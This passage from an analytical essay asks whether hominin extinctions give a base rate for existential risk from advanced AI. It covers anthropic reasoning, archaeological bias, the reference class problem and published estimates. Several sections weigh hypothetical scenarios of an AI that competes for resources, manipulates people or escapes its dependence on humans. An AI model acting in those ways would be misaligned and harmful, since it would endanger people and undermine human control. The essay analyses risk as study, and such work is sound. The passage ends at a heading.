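An *observation selection effect* is a bias that arises because some outcomes leave nobody, or nobody of the right kind, to observe them. Here, the unobserved outcome would be lasting coexistence. Suppose a lineage can develop science only after its rivals are gone. Every scientist would then belong to a sole surviving lineage, even if rival lineages usually coexisted for a long time.

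Suppose a single rival lineage had a 0.9 probability of vanishing if intelligent lineages usually eliminate their rivals (exclusion), and a 0.3 probability if they don't. Finding the rival gone then favours exclusion by 3 to 1. Someone who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely would now put the probability of exclusion at 75 percent.

Now suppose that a world with a sole survivor always produces "askers", people able to investigate what happened, but a shared world produces them only 10 percent of the time. The table applies these figures to 1,000 imaginary planets, each home to a lineage like ours and one rival. It assumes that every planet with askers has the same number of them.

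| Planets out of 1,000 | Exclusion is the norm | Exclusion is not the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Rival gone, with askers | 900 | 300 |
| Rival still there, with askers | 10 | 70 |
| Rival still there, no askers | 90 | 630 |
| All planets with askers | 910 | 370 |
| Share of planets with askers where the rival is gone | 98.9% | 81.1% |

On either hypothesis, most askers find themselves alone. If we assume that askers exist and consider only what they find, the evidence favours exclusion by 98.9 to 81.1, or about 1.2 to 1. That would raise a 50 percent probability of exclusion to only 55 percent.

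But askers also exist on more planets if exclusion is the norm, 910 compared with 370, or about 2.5 to 1. If we count their existence as evidence too, we multiply the two ratios and get back to 3 to 1. The selection effect weakens the evidence only if we take the existence of askers as given.

### Self-sampling and self-indication

Philosophers disagree about whether to treat it that way. In *Anthropic Bias* (2002), Bostrom develops the *self-sampling assumption*, under which people should reason as if they were a random member of their reference class, which here means a group of observers, not a group of past cases. For the 1,000 planets, this means comparing 98.9 percent with 81.1 percent, which gives a ratio of 1.2 to 1. Under the *self-indication assumption*, people should take their own existence as evidence that there are many observers. Adding this to self-sampling restores the ratio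 of 3 to 1. Bostrom accepts self-sampling and rejects self-indication.

Each position has an awkward consequence, as the statistician Radford Neal explains in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). Self-sampling alone leads to the Doomsday argument. A person alive today is roughly the 60 billionth human, which is more likely if only a few hundred billion people will ever live than if hundreds of trillions will. We should therefore expect humanity to end sooner than the ordinary evidence suggests. Self-indication leads to the problem of the "presumptuous philosopher". If one theory implies ten trillion intelligent species and another implies ten, he favors the first by a trillion to one, and almost no experiment would change his mind.

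Self-sampling also depends on who belongs to the reference class. If it includes only people who wonder why their lineage is alone, every member finds the rival gone under either hypothesis, so the ratio becomes 1 to 1 and the disappearance is no evidence for either. Neal objects that the choice of reference class shouldn't change what we believe about the world, because it doesn't express a belief about it. He shows that the choice makes no difference when someone uses both assumptions, provided the class includes everyone who could have observed the same things.

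Neal's own method replaces both assumptions. Under it, people should reason from the fact that someone with all their memories exists somewhere, and ignore the further fact that they are that person. Our memories include learning that the Neanderthals are gone. Each planet where a rival species vanished adds a small chance that someone with those memories exists. There are three times as many of these planets if exclusion is the norm, so Neal's method also gives 3 to 1.

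Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, defend a different method, which they compare to running a simulation of the universe. The program picks at random one of the beings that arise and returns that being's details, or reports that none arose. With 1,000 planets, the simulation is practically certain to contain someone, so the method compares the shares of askers and gives 1.2 to 1. With only one planet, the simulation may well be empty. The probability that it returns someone whose rival has gone is 0.9 on one hypothesis and 0.3 on the other, so the ratio is 3 to 1.

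On this method, the strength of the hominin evidence depends partly on how many planets like Earth exist, which nobody knows. Brewer and colleagues also point out that self-sampling presupposes the reasoner's existence, so the starting odds must already account for it. Someone who chose even odds without considering their own existence has left out part of the evidence.

Philosophers still dispute whether evidence is legitimate when only survivors could have gathered it. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) accepts that nobody could observe a lifeless world, but argues that this doesn't explain why a world with observers exists. Similarly, even if nobody would ask about extinct hominins in a world where several lineages had survived, that wouldn't explain why only one survived in ours.

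### The anthropic shadow

A similar dispute concerns natural disasters. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that past records make the deadliest disasters look too rare, because nobody is left to record the worst ones. Its example is a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50 percent chance of happening in a million years and that humans would have only a 10 percent chance of surviving. Half of all possible histories then have no eruption, and another 5 percent have an eruption that humans survive. Among the histories with survivors, only 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9 percent, include an eruption. The true chance of 50 percent is 5.5 times as high.

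Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom call the unobservable histories the *anthropic shadow*. They say it affects hazards that could have destroyed our species, that are uncertain enough, and whose frequency we know mainly from Earth's own past. They don't list competition with other hominins as an example, but it meets all three conditions. The shadow could bias the record in both directions. If few people ask this question in worlds where several lineages survive, the record overstates how often one lineage eliminates another. But histories in which both lineages died are also hidden, so the record could understate how often competition destroys both.

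Thomas argues that the shadow makes essentially no difference to estimates of risk. In his version of the volcano example, Jack belongs to a long line of Earthlings who have lived through some eruptions, and he wants to estimate how often eruptions happen. Thomas agrees that, given Jack's survival, the eruptions he finds suggest that the true rate is higher than the observed rate. But he argues that the long survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, and that the two effects cancel, so Jack can trust the observed rate. Thomas thinks Ćirković and his co-authors consider only the first effect.

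Thomas supports this by comparing Jack with Jill, who knows everything Jack knows about Earth's history but lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Unlike Jack, Jill could have found Earth lifeless, so she has no reason to correct the record for an anthropic shadow. Jack has the same information about volcanoes, so he has no reason to either. The only thing he knows that she doesn't is that he is Jack, which is not evidence about how often volcanoes erupt. Thomas says that what matters is the evidence people have, not whether they could have had different evidence.

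*Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier forum post, makes a similar point using an example in which nobody dies. On a hypothetical planet, catastrophes can change the colour of the sky. People who still see a blue sky will tend to have had fewer catastrophes than average, but they can't learn anything about the risk from the sky that their historical records don't already show.

Jill's reasoning also applies to the hominins. A Martian observing Earth would find that the Neanderthals are extinct and that the surviving humans study them. In the worked example, the probability of that combination is 0.9 if exclusion is the norm and 0.3 if it isn't. The Martian would therefore favour exclusion by 3 to 1, and Thomas's argument implies that we should too.

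Thomas also finds a problem in Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' estimate of natural extinction risk. They worried that if humans needed a long, safe period to evolve into scientists, any human scientist would find one in the past, however dangerous the world was. Thomas replies that the safe period still happened and is good evidence that the risk is low. So our survival is some evidence about the risk from asteroids and volcanoes, though not about whether rivals can last together.

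He acknowledges that his conclusion rests on the disputed assumption that people in ordinary situations should match their confidence to known chances, without first asking what they would believe if they had no idea who they were. A committed self-sampler could reject this assumption. But the comparison with Jill is persuasive for a single planet with a known history, because it is hard to say what she could learn from the fossils that we could not.

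### Do shared worlds produce fewer askers?

Even for a self-sampler, the size of the correction depends on the 10 percent figure, which was only an illustration. The next table gives the odds under self-sampling for other values. If *k* is the average number of askers in a shared world for each asker in a sole-survivor world, the odds in favour of exclusion are

3 × (0.3 + 0.7k) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1k)

| Askers in a shared world, relative to a sole-survivor world (k) | Odds for exclusion | Probability of exclusion, starting from 50% |
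|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 to 1 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 2.1 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 | 3.0 to 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 4.6 to 1 | 82% |

The last row describes a shared world where both lineages take up science and each has as many askers as a sole survivor would. If exclusion were not the norm, most askers would then have living rivals, so finding ourselves alone would be stronger evidence for exclusion than the simple calculation suggests. The selection effect can therefore raise the odds of exclusion as well as lower them.

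Worlds shared by several intelligent lineages may produce fewer observers who ask this question, for two reasons. A lineage that has every continent to itself can reach a larger population, and science may need large, well-connected populations. Rival lineages might also fight for so long that neither could build cities or libraries.

The history of our own species gives more reason to doubt a large difference. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) dates the first behaviourally modern humans, with symbolic thought, complex toolmaking and signs of cultural transmission, to about 77,000 years ago. The abilities that science depends on therefore appeared more than 30,000 years before the Neanderthals disappeared. People later took up farming and built cities in the Americas, where Neanderthals never lived, without help from Europe, so a surviving Neanderthal population in France is unlikely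 to have stopped them.

A rival might have delayed science by thousands of years, but people would still have studied the past eventually. They would not have to ask our particular question to count as observers. In a shared world, nobody would ask why the rivals had vanished, but scholars might well ask why two intelligent lineages had lasted so long, and their evidence would count against exclusion.

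So there is no good reason to set *k* as low as 0.1. Even a value of 0.5 would allow generously for the effects of rivalry, and it leaves odds of about 2 to 1. The connections between the cases weaken the hominin count more than any shortage of askers does.

### Choosing a case for its outcome

Writers may pick striking cases whether or not their own existence depended on the outcome. In Thomas's example, David seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has ever had a fatal heart attack. This tells him almost nothing about the diet, because he chose people who had already reached 100. If he had chosen them at random when they were young, their survival would be good evidence.

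Someone who wants a warning about AI and looks through prehistory for a vanished rival is in David's position. Suppose there were eight rival lineages, each with an independent 0.3 chance of disappearing. The probability that at least one disappeared is 1 − 0.7^8, or about 94 percent. With a 0.9 chance for each, it is almost 100 percent. A writer could therefore find an example at either rate, and a reader who hears only about that example learns almost nothing about the rate.

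This doesn't affect the possibility claim, which needs only one real case, however it was found. Estimating a rate requires choosing cases by a rule that ignores how they ended. Longrich's list of the human species alive 300,000 years ago comes closer to this than citing only the Neanderthals.

The rule also has to include cases where nothing dramatic happened, such as the long coexistence of *Paranthropus boisei* with *Homo erectus* or of Neanderthals with Denisovans. These cases are easy to leave out because they don't make good stories.

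### The survivor's account

Archaeologists have often explained the Neanderthals' disappearance by saying that modern humans were better at something. Villa and Roebroeks (2014), in *Neandertal Demise*, call this a "modern human superiority complex". They reviewed 11 hypotheses, most of which credit modern humans with an advantage such as better language, weapons, diet, social networks or capacity for invention. To keep the comparison fair, they compared Neanderthals only with modern humans who lived between 200,000 and 40,000 years ago. They found no adequate archaeological support for any of the hypotheses.

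Neanderthals were making glue long before people in South Africa made the glue that some researchers took as a sign of modern thinking. People there used it to fix stone tools to handles about 70,000 years ago. Experiments suggest it was a mixture of plant gum, beeswax and powdered ochre, and they had to dry it carefully by a fire. Neanderthals were making pitch from birch bark about 200,000 years ago, which involved heating the bark to between 340 and 400 °C while keeping out oxygen.

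Another hypothesis was that Neanderthals hardly ever invented anything. Its supporters pointed to two South African toolmaking traditions that seemed to have lasted less than 10,000 years each, which suggested that people there were constantly changing their methods. Newer dates, which some specialists dispute, make both traditions much longer, about as long as Neanderthal traditions in Europe.

Villa and Roebroeks trace the problem partly to the habit of measuring modern behaviour against the later art and tools of European *Homo sapiens*. They also compare the Neanderthals' fate with that of Europe's last hunter-gatherers, whom farmers from the Near East began to displace about 7,500 years ago. Scholars don't attribute that replacement to a difference in intelligence.

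Villa and Roebroeks's review can't show that the two lineages were mentally equal, since it covers only abilities that leave archaeological traces. Some differences also remain. Neanderthals knew how to make bladelets, which are very small blades, but modern humans made them far more often. At the French site of Combe Grenal, bladelets were only about 5 percent of the stone tools in the relevant layers. Villa and Roebroeks see this as a difference in frequency, not in competence. A critic could reply that how often people use an invention matters as much as whether they can make it.

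Sahlins, in his 2026 book *Neanderthals Among Us*, links explanations of the Neanderthal extinction to the worries of their time. In 2011 the Glasgow Herald reported a technical study of population growth under the headline "Immigrants Halt Neanderthal Era". Climate-based explanations have gained ground over the past 20 years, as concern about global warming has grown. Another explanation is that Neanderthals died out because they were too conservative to innovate. Sahlins links this belief to the value placed on innovation in present-day capitalism, and traces the belief back to 19th-century anthropologists who said much the same about living peoples they called "savages".

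Hoel's essay fits the pattern. It describes slightly cleverer newcomers wiping out a people, and he published it just after a menacing chatbot had made many readers think about AI becoming cleverer than humans.

But a theory can suit the mood of its time and still be true. Concern about global warming also led to funding for much better records of past climate, and people with no interest in Neanderthals can check those records. Sahlins gives us reason to examine a convenient explanation more closely, but not to reject it.

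### From the story into the data

Bias of this kind can affect what counts as a find as well as how people describe the finds, which makes it harder to correct. *Neanderthals as familiar strangers and the human spark* describes a double standard in which researchers assume that their own group was capable and the other group incapable until someone proves otherwise.

Suppose *Homo sapiens* and another lineage each made 50 of the 100 ornaments that archaeologists have found from one period. Only 20 lay beside identifiable bones, 10 for each lineage. If archaeologists assign the other 80 to *Homo sapiens* because ornaments look modern, the published record will show 90 for *Homo sapiens* and 10 for the other lineage. Even a later researcher who counts carefully will find a ninefold difference because of how the ornaments were assigned.

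Conclusions about Neanderthals can depend on bones found with tools at a few sites, as with the Châtelperronian tools of France and northern Spain. Gravina, Bachellerie and colleagues (2018), in *No Reliable Evidence for a Neanderthal-Châtelperronian Association at La Roche-à-Pierrot, Saint-Césaire*, note that the case for Neanderthal makers rested on bones from only two sites, and they reject the evidence from Saint-Césaire. *The intrusive nature of the Châtelperronian in the Iberian Peninsula* cites protein evidence that Neanderthals made the tools at the other site, Arcy-sur-Cure. Whether Neanderthals were the makers affects their reputation, because Arcy also yielded ornaments and bone tools, and it affects estimates of how long they overlapped with *Homo sapiens*.

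Assumptions about archaeology can also influence biology. Villa and Roebroeks warn that researchers who expect Neanderthals to have been less intelligent tend to read too much into small differences in anatomy or genes. Scholars who want to restore the Neanderthals' reputation may make the opposite error and be too quick to credit them with a doubtful burial or ornament.

This bias matters for claims about why the other lineages disappeared and which lineage was more intelligent, and so for the step from "one lineage will disappear" to "the less intelligent one will". It doesn't change the number of lineages that disappeared. Even the idea that *Homo sapiens* was the more successful lineage depends on how success is measured. Klotz points out that intelligent judges tend to define success by what intelligence is good at, such as technology and control of the environment, and he proposes persistence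 as a more neutral test. According to Villa and Roebroeks, Neanderthals lived in Eurasia for more than 300,000 years, which is about as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed so far.

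## Are hominins the right comparison group for AI?

Even if the hominin extinction rate were known exactly, using it to forecast how people will fare beside advanced AI would assume that their situation belongs in the same reference class as the Neanderthals'. Nothing in the fossil record requires that assumption. Their situation also resembles that of gorillas living beside humans, mammoths after hunters arrived, and people who lived through earlier frightening inventions. The rates for these classes can differ more than a hundredfold.

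### One event, many classes

Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Take again the town where 30 percent of new restaurants closed within a year. Suppose that 80 percent closed on one street, but only 10 percent of chain restaurants closed across the town. A chain now plans to open on that street. Its chance of closing is 30, 80 or 10 percent, depending on the class used. The class that fits best, chain restaurants on that street, is empty because no chain has opened there before. All three rates are correct, so more careful counting would not show which one to use.

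Many philosophers regard the problem as fatal to frequentism, the view that a probability is how often something happens in a class of cases. Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the other main accounts of probability have their own versions of the problem. One of these accounts is subjectivism, on which a probability is a person's degree of confidence. A subjectivist may hold any consistent opinion about the restaurant, but if she wants to base it on a record, she has to decide which one. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) likewise concludes that the real difficulty is which objective facts should constrain our confidence about a single case, not how to interpret the word "probability".

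Hans Reichenbach, a leading frequentist, recommended estimating a probability from the narrowest reference class for which reliable statistics exist. Only two hominin lineages, the Neanderthals and Denisovans, were about as intelligent as *Homo sapiens* and are known to have met it, and two cases are too few for reliable statistics. Including other animals adds hundreds of cases, but most of them are much less like us.

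*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions, although they cannot solve it for an individual prediction. A hospital that forecasts the recovery of thousands of patients can check afterwards which ways of grouping them worked. Machines as capable as people will arrive only once, and nobody can check the groupings beforehand.

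### What a base rate assumes about the next case

A base rate applies to a new case only if the new case and the old ones are *exchangeable*, meaning that, for all we know, the new case could have been any member of the class. Formally, the probability we assign to a set of outcomes must not depend on which case had which outcome.

Placing the encounter between humans and advanced AI in the same reference class as those of *Homo sapiens* with Neanderthals and with Denisovans means treating the three as exchangeable. If we learned that the party already there survived in exactly one of the three, but not which, someone who considers them exchangeable would give each a one-in-three chance of being that one. Anyone who would give the AI case a higher or lower chance does not really consider it a member of the class.

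The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved why this condition matters. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, sets out the theorem: if someone regards an endless series of yes-or-no cases as exchangeable, their beliefs are the same as if each case were a toss of one coin whose bias they don't know. If *p* is the coin's chance of landing on "loss", the probability of any particular sequence with *s* losses in *n* cases is

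the average of pˢ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ over all values of p

with each value weighted by how plausible it seemed at the start. Past tosses are evidence about the bias, and the bias determines what to expect from the next toss. Laplace's rule of succession is the case where every bias starts out equally plausible. But if the AI case is a toss of a different coin, the earlier tosses are no guide to it unless the two coins have something in common.

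Cases can differ and still be exchangeable. Neanderthals and Denisovans lived in different places and climates, but we have little idea which of them those differences favoured, so it is reasonable to treat them alike. This reasoning doesn't extend to AI, which differs from any hominin in several ways that each clearly make one outcome more likely.

### Freitas-Groff's newcomers

Freitas-Groff's 2023 report examines the choice of reference class in the most detail. For each class, he looked for the frequency of extinction, the share of resources the newcomer took over, or both.

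He gave the most weight to a class he calls "relatively superintelligent species", in which AI is the newcomer and humans are among the existing species. He favoured it because people already use this comparison informally when they worry about AI, and because most arguments about AI risk are about intelligence in general. If intelligent agents tend to seek resources and protect themselves whatever their goals, clever animals should too, and we can look at what they have done to their neighbours.

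Humans have driven many species extinct. About half of megafauna species, the large animals such as mammoths, died out between roughly 40,000 and 4,000 years ago, soon after people reached the regions where they lived. But Freitas-Groff did not want to rely on humans alone, since other intelligent animals have not, to his knowledge, driven anything extinct. He also divided the human figure by the number of great ape species, which is eight including our own, and by the number of primate species, about 450. The table gives his results for four groups of affected animals.

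| Animals affected | Humans as the only newcomer | Averaged over great apes | Averaged over primates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna, counted by genus | 67% | 17% | 0.9% |
| Megafauna, counted by species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Large and medium-sized mammals | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| All mammals, projected over the next 100 years | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

A genus is a group of related species. For the first row he divided by the number of genera, which is four for great apes and 72 for primates.

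He also included mammals introduced to islands by people. They arrive suddenly with abilities new to the ecosystem, though they are not always more intelligent than the local animals. Each introduced predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced plant-eaters did not raise it. The estimates in this one class therefore range from zero to 67 percent.

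He summarised them with two averages. For 50 years, the arithmetic mean is 6.7 percent and the geometric mean is 0.52 percent. His geometric mean multiplies the odds instead of adding the percentages, so very small estimates pull it down much further. For example, the arithmetic mean of 50 percent and 0.11 percent is 25 percent. Their odds are 1 and about 0.0011, and the square root of the product is 0.033, which makes their geometric mean 3.2 percent when converted back to a probability. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaced zeros with the next-lowest value. A later part of the same document gives these 50-year means as 8.2 and 0.9 percent, so the second digit of any of these figures means little. He calls the whole exercise rough.

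Limiting the risk to a fixed period requires a larger assumption, about how fast AI would act. The megafauna took up to 36,000 years to disappear. If that loss had been spread evenly, about 0.1 percent of it would have occurred in any 50 years, but the extinctions came in bursts as people reached new continents. Freitas-Groff combined two views of AI's speed. In one, AI acts no faster than a biological species and causes almost no extinctions in 50 years. In the other, its effect depends on how much computation it has done. He estimated how many computations all human brains had performed by the time the megafauna died out, and used a forecast of future computing to project when AI would match that total. He put the chance of this happening within 10 years at about 25 percent and treated it as certain within 50. The average risk over AI's whole existence, 8.9 percent, therefore falls only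 to 6.7 percent over 50 years but to 1.6 percent over 10. Someone who doubts that AI's effect depends on computation would get a far lower 50-year figure from the same fossils.

### Is it right to divide by the other apes?

Dividing by eight treats the new AI as a great ape picked at random. If *q* is the chance that AI would affect other species as humans have, the estimate is *q* × 50 percent. Dividing by eight sets *q* at one in eight, and dividing by 450 sets it at one in 450.

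Choosing humans because humans caused the extinctions is selecting a case for its outcome, the same mistake as judging a diet by people who have already reached 100. A fair comparison group has to include every species that was much more intelligent than its neighbours, whatever happened next. In a footnote, Freitas-Groff quotes Joe Carlsmith's observation that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled their fate. If a gap in intelligence were enough by itself to cause extinctions, we would expect chimpanzees to have caused more of them.

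The forecast is about AI more capable than humans, so a forecaster should take that into account when choosing a comparison group. Nobody would estimate the damage from a ten-kilometre asteroid by averaging over every pebble that has burned up in the atmosphere. The record of chimpanzees and gorillas is good evidence against the claim that any cleverer newcomer displaces its neighbours, but it has little bearing on a newcomer past whatever threshold humans crossed, perhaps when they began to accumulate knowledge over generations. Freitas-Groff leans slightly towards thinking his estimates are too low, because absolute intelligence should matter as well as relative intelligence. He also thinks they could be too high, because humans may get to design the AI.

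The divisor is also rather arbitrary. Counting genera instead of species raises the ape-adjusted figure for megafauna from 6 to 17 percent. The other seven great apes are close relatives that share a way of life, so their harmless records are not seven independent observations. Counting them as one case would make the divisor two and the estimate 25 percent.

He counted only living species to exclude very short-lived ones, but this also excludes every extinct hominin. Adding the Neanderthals and Denisovans would make ten species and lower the estimate to 5 percent, assuming that neither drove another species extinct. Adding 18 extinct species of *Homo* would lower it to about 2 percent. These lineages make AI look dangerous when we count them as victims, but would make it look safer when we count them as newcomers. Neither count is wrong, because the Neanderthals were intelligent newcomers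 to some places and were already established when *Homo sapiens* arrived.

Freitas-Groff also left hominins out of the species already present when a newcomer arrived, because he found their base rate too unclear. They still influenced the result indirectly. His rough hominin estimate of one in 18 was close to the average for other animals, and he says this led him to give the species class more weight. The agreement is probably a coincidence, because the hominin estimate mostly counts lineages that never met *Homo sapiens*.

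### Wider and narrower classes of neighbours

The reader who raised hominins with Freitas-Groff wanted a narrower class of neighbours, but we could also widen the class to include our closest living relatives, the other great apes. All seven species still exist, although all are endangered. The table shows the effect of including them.

| Neighbours of *H. sapiens* | Disappeared | Raw rate | Rule of succession |
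|---|---|---|---|
| Lineages known to have met *H. sapiens* | 2 of 2 | 100% | 75% |
| Those two and the seven other living great apes | 2 of 9 | 22% | 27% |
| The seven lineages left on Longrich's list and the seven apes | 7 of 14 | 50% | 50% |
| The seven living apes alone | 0 of 7 | 0% | 11% |

The apes lower the rate a great deal, but partly because of how we chose them. A class of *living* great apes excludes any that died out, so the zero in the last row was guaranteed. A fair version would start with all the great ape lineages alive when *Homo sapiens* appeared and track whether each one survived.

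The apes' survival is still evidence that a species can live near a more intelligent one for 300,000 years. They probably survived partly because they live in forests and eat mostly fruit and leaves, while Neanderthals hunted the same herds as *Homo sapiens*. For most of that time people also had little use for the apes' forests. Ape numbers have fallen most steeply in the past century or so, as farming, logging and hunting reached them. This suggests that long coexistence is a poor guide to what happens once the more powerful party expands its reach.

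The effect of including the apes also depends on which outcome we count. If the outcome is losing control of one's future, gorillas and chimpanzees count as losses, and the rate for the second row returns to 100 percent. Freitas-Groff found a similar difference across all his classes. His averages for AI control over resources now available to humans were about 16 to 26 percent, compared with 0.03 to 4 percent for human extinction by 2070. In the discussion of his report, he added that AI control of resources would not necessarily end human autonomy, because people might still decide what AI systems do with them.

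In a much wider comparison group, general intelligence looks like a weakness rather than an advantage. Klotz compares *Homo sapiens* with the most durable lineages on Earth and finds general intelligence in none of them. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years and cyanobacteria at least 2.7 billion. When an asteroid killed about three-quarters of all species 66 million years ago, small bodies, broad diets and burrowing helped animals survive, and brain size is not among the factors researchers identified. Klotz also cites a study that found larger-brained mammals at greater risk of extinction. By this comparison, AI's own survival would be at risk, and Klotz thinks this would be true even of a well-aligned AI, one whose goals match human values.

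His comparison class has the same flaw as the class of living apes, since he picked horseshoe crabs and cyanobacteria because they had survived. Most lineages without general intelligence have also gone extinct. He also compares whole groups of species with a single species. Larger-brained mammals are at risk because they have long pregnancies, late weaning and small litters, none of which applies to software that anyone can copy in seconds.

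### Does AI belong among the newcomers?

In a 2023 essay, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that past extinctions are no guide to AI. They deny that more intelligent species naturally eliminate less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, the spread of land plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped cause a mass extinction that wiped out three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants.

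When one species does drive another extinct, they write, it does so by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consumption, or by changing the climate or habitat. They then consider whether AI "as it stands" could do any of these to people. AI does not compete with people for resources, they argue, because people supply its energy, raw materials, chips and networks. It cannot physically hunt anyone, and it could kill large numbers of people only if someone gave it control of weapons of mass destruction. The people who build and power the data centres control its effect on the climate.

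Richards and colleagues conclude that mutual benefit is more likely than competition. A superintelligent machine would presumably understand that it needs people as much as people need oxygen-producing plants. It could do without them only after somebody had automated mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories, data-centre construction, cable laying and the logistics that connect them. They expect robotics to develop much more slowly than software, so people could intervene at each step.

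If an AI would stop working without humans, that is a serious objection to the hominin comparison in particular. *Homo sapiens* did not need Neanderthals for food, tools or anything else. The AI's dependence would clearly favour human survival, and cases with a known difference of that sort are not exchangeable.

However, AI's dependence on people may be temporary. People still run most of that supply chain in 2026, so the central premise holds for now, but that reflects the current state of technology. Governments and companies have reasons to automate the remaining work, because a rival that does so first may gain a military or commercial advantage. People depended on working horses until they had engines, and afterwards kept far fewer of them. Even while AI needs human labour, it needs only the people who keep the power stations and factories going, a small part of humanity. A checkpoint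 is also useful only if people recognise it and are willing to stop there.

The premise about resources is weaker. Data centres use land, water and electricity that people also want. At present companies, rather than AI systems, are competing with other people for these resources, but the same demand could continue under a system that made its own decisions. A capable AI with no regard for people might cover farmland with solar panels, which would combine the first of the three routes with the third. It could also pay or persuade people to act for it. Richards and colleagues acknowledge that AI could manipulate people, and propose better public understanding of AI and tools to detect deception, much as companies train staff to spot fraudulent emails.

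Freitas-Groff answers the general point about causes differently. Disease, hunting and over-harvesting seem irrelevant to a machine, but he sees them all as examples of a species expanding into an ecosystem and using it without regard to its neighbours. An AI that used resources without regard to humans would be another example. This argument works if the neighbours' fate depends mainly on the newcomer's indifference, but it is less convincing if the details of each case matter. They did for megafauna, because slow-breeding animals that had never seen a human hunter were unusually easy to wipe out.

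Freitas-Groff also thinks there is little empirical support for competitive exclusion, the ecological principle that most resembles the claim that humans and AI cannot coexist. He counts the rarity of extinctions caused by other species as some evidence against the principle.

People design AI systems and can try to give them goals that include human welfare, whereas Neanderthals could not choose what *Homo sapiens* was like. People and machines also cannot have children together, so absorption through interbreeding has no direct equivalent with AI.

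Some differences make AI look more dangerous than the hominin record suggests. One commenter on Freitas-Groff's summary feared that base rates would create a false sense of security, because AI could threaten all carbon-based life, for example by removing oxygen from the atmosphere to stop its machinery corroding. No hominin could have done anything similar, and an AI that did not need food or breathable air would have less reason to keep the planet habitable.

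A forecaster who is unsure whether AI belongs with the hominins can give the class partial weight. Let *w* be the probability that it belongs, and *b* the estimate the forecaster would make without any hominin evidence. Using the 75 percent that follows from two losses in two cases, the combined estimate is

w × 75% + (1 − w) × b

If *b* is 10 percent, a *w* of 0.5 gives about 43 percent and a *w* of 0.1 gives about 17 percent. Fossils can't determine *w* because it is a judgement about machines. In this example, changing *w* affects the result more than adding another extinct lineage would.

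### Reference class tennis

Some people conclude that forecasters should not use reference classes for AI. Psychologists call an estimate from the record of similar cases the *outside view*, and one that reasons from the details of the case at hand the *inside view*. Freitas-Groff defends the outside view with research on forecasting. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that it is much more likely to be realistic when people apply both methods equally well, and Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it. Freitas-Groff adds that many reference-class forecasts feel wrong, so people should not reject one for AI because it feels wrong.

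The evidence for that advice comes largely from questions that had many similar cases and answers that forecasters could check. Someone estimating how long a building project will take, for example, can look at hundreds of finished projects. With AI, most of the disagreement is about which cases are similar, and skill in adjusting from a known base rate does not settle that.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, objected to one use of reference classes in his post *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. According to Freitas-Groff, much of the post is about people who cite a reference class to end a discussion. When someone points out how the present case differs, they respond that such reasoning is unreliable and that the answer already follows from the class. Freitas-Groff replies that a reference class should begin a conversation.

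A related complaint is that the method turns into "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps citing classes that favour its view and the argument makes no progress. An optimist can cite nuclear power or the printing press, and a pessimist can cite the Neanderthals. Freitas-Groff finds this objection informative but not very damaging, because some classes are more plausible than others, the spread of rates gives an idea of what is reasonable, and comparing the classes shows which one a person must rely on to reach a high or a low estimate. The table gives his arithmetic means for 50 years.

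| Reference class | Outcome | 50-year mean |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively superintelligent species | Other species go extinct | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Human extinction | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Serious defect | 2.3% |
| AI systems to date | Eight billion deaths | 0.07% |
| Asteroids, pandemics and other known threats | Human extinction | 0.005% |

The highest figure is more than 1,200 times the lowest. The rows also differ greatly in quality. No invention has caused human extinction, so the second row reflects his starting assumption. That assumption gives a probability of 1 ÷ (2 + 2*n*) after *n* harmless inventions, or 5 percent after nine. He describes the fit to the data on AI incidents as tenuous, and an incident such as a faulty car is far less severe than a catastrophe.

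Freitas-Groff notes that most of his reference classes don't support a better-than-even chance of doom, and that the estimate rises the more someone relies on what humans have done to other animals. Anyone who gets 75 percent or more from base rates alone is relying on a narrow class, such as the hominins that met *Homo sapiens*, and has to justify choosing it over wider ones.

This range of base rates cannot replace argument about AI itself. Freitas-Groff recommends starting from a base rate and then asking how strongly each further argument favours one outcome over the other. Suppose the inside-view case for disaster multiplies the odds of disaster by five. The probability of disaster is then about 2.6 percent starting from his geometric mean of 0.52 percent, 26 percent starting from his arithmetic mean of 6.7 percent, and 94 percent starting from the 75 percent for the two hominins. Two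 people who agree about the argument can therefore reach very different probabilities if they start from different reference classes.

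## Do the hominin cases show a possibility or a probability?

A defender of the AI argument who can't justify a reference class, or who thinks two cases are too few for a rate, can still cite the Neanderthals as an *existence proof*, a case that shows something can happen but not how often. Doing so means dropping the base-rate claim and keeping only the possibility claim.

kpurens gives a classic example in *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, the post that drew the comment about *Ardipithecus*. Naturalists of the 18th century disagreed about whether a species could go extinct, until the anatomist Georges Cuvier used mammoth fossils to show that at least one had. His finding showed that species can go extinct, but not how often they do.

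An existence proof also doesn't establish the conditions under which extinction can happen. The Neanderthals were some tens of thousands of people scattered across ice-age Eurasia. We can't learn from fossils whether eight billion people with hospitals, grain stores and radio could die out too.

### What the Neanderthal case proves

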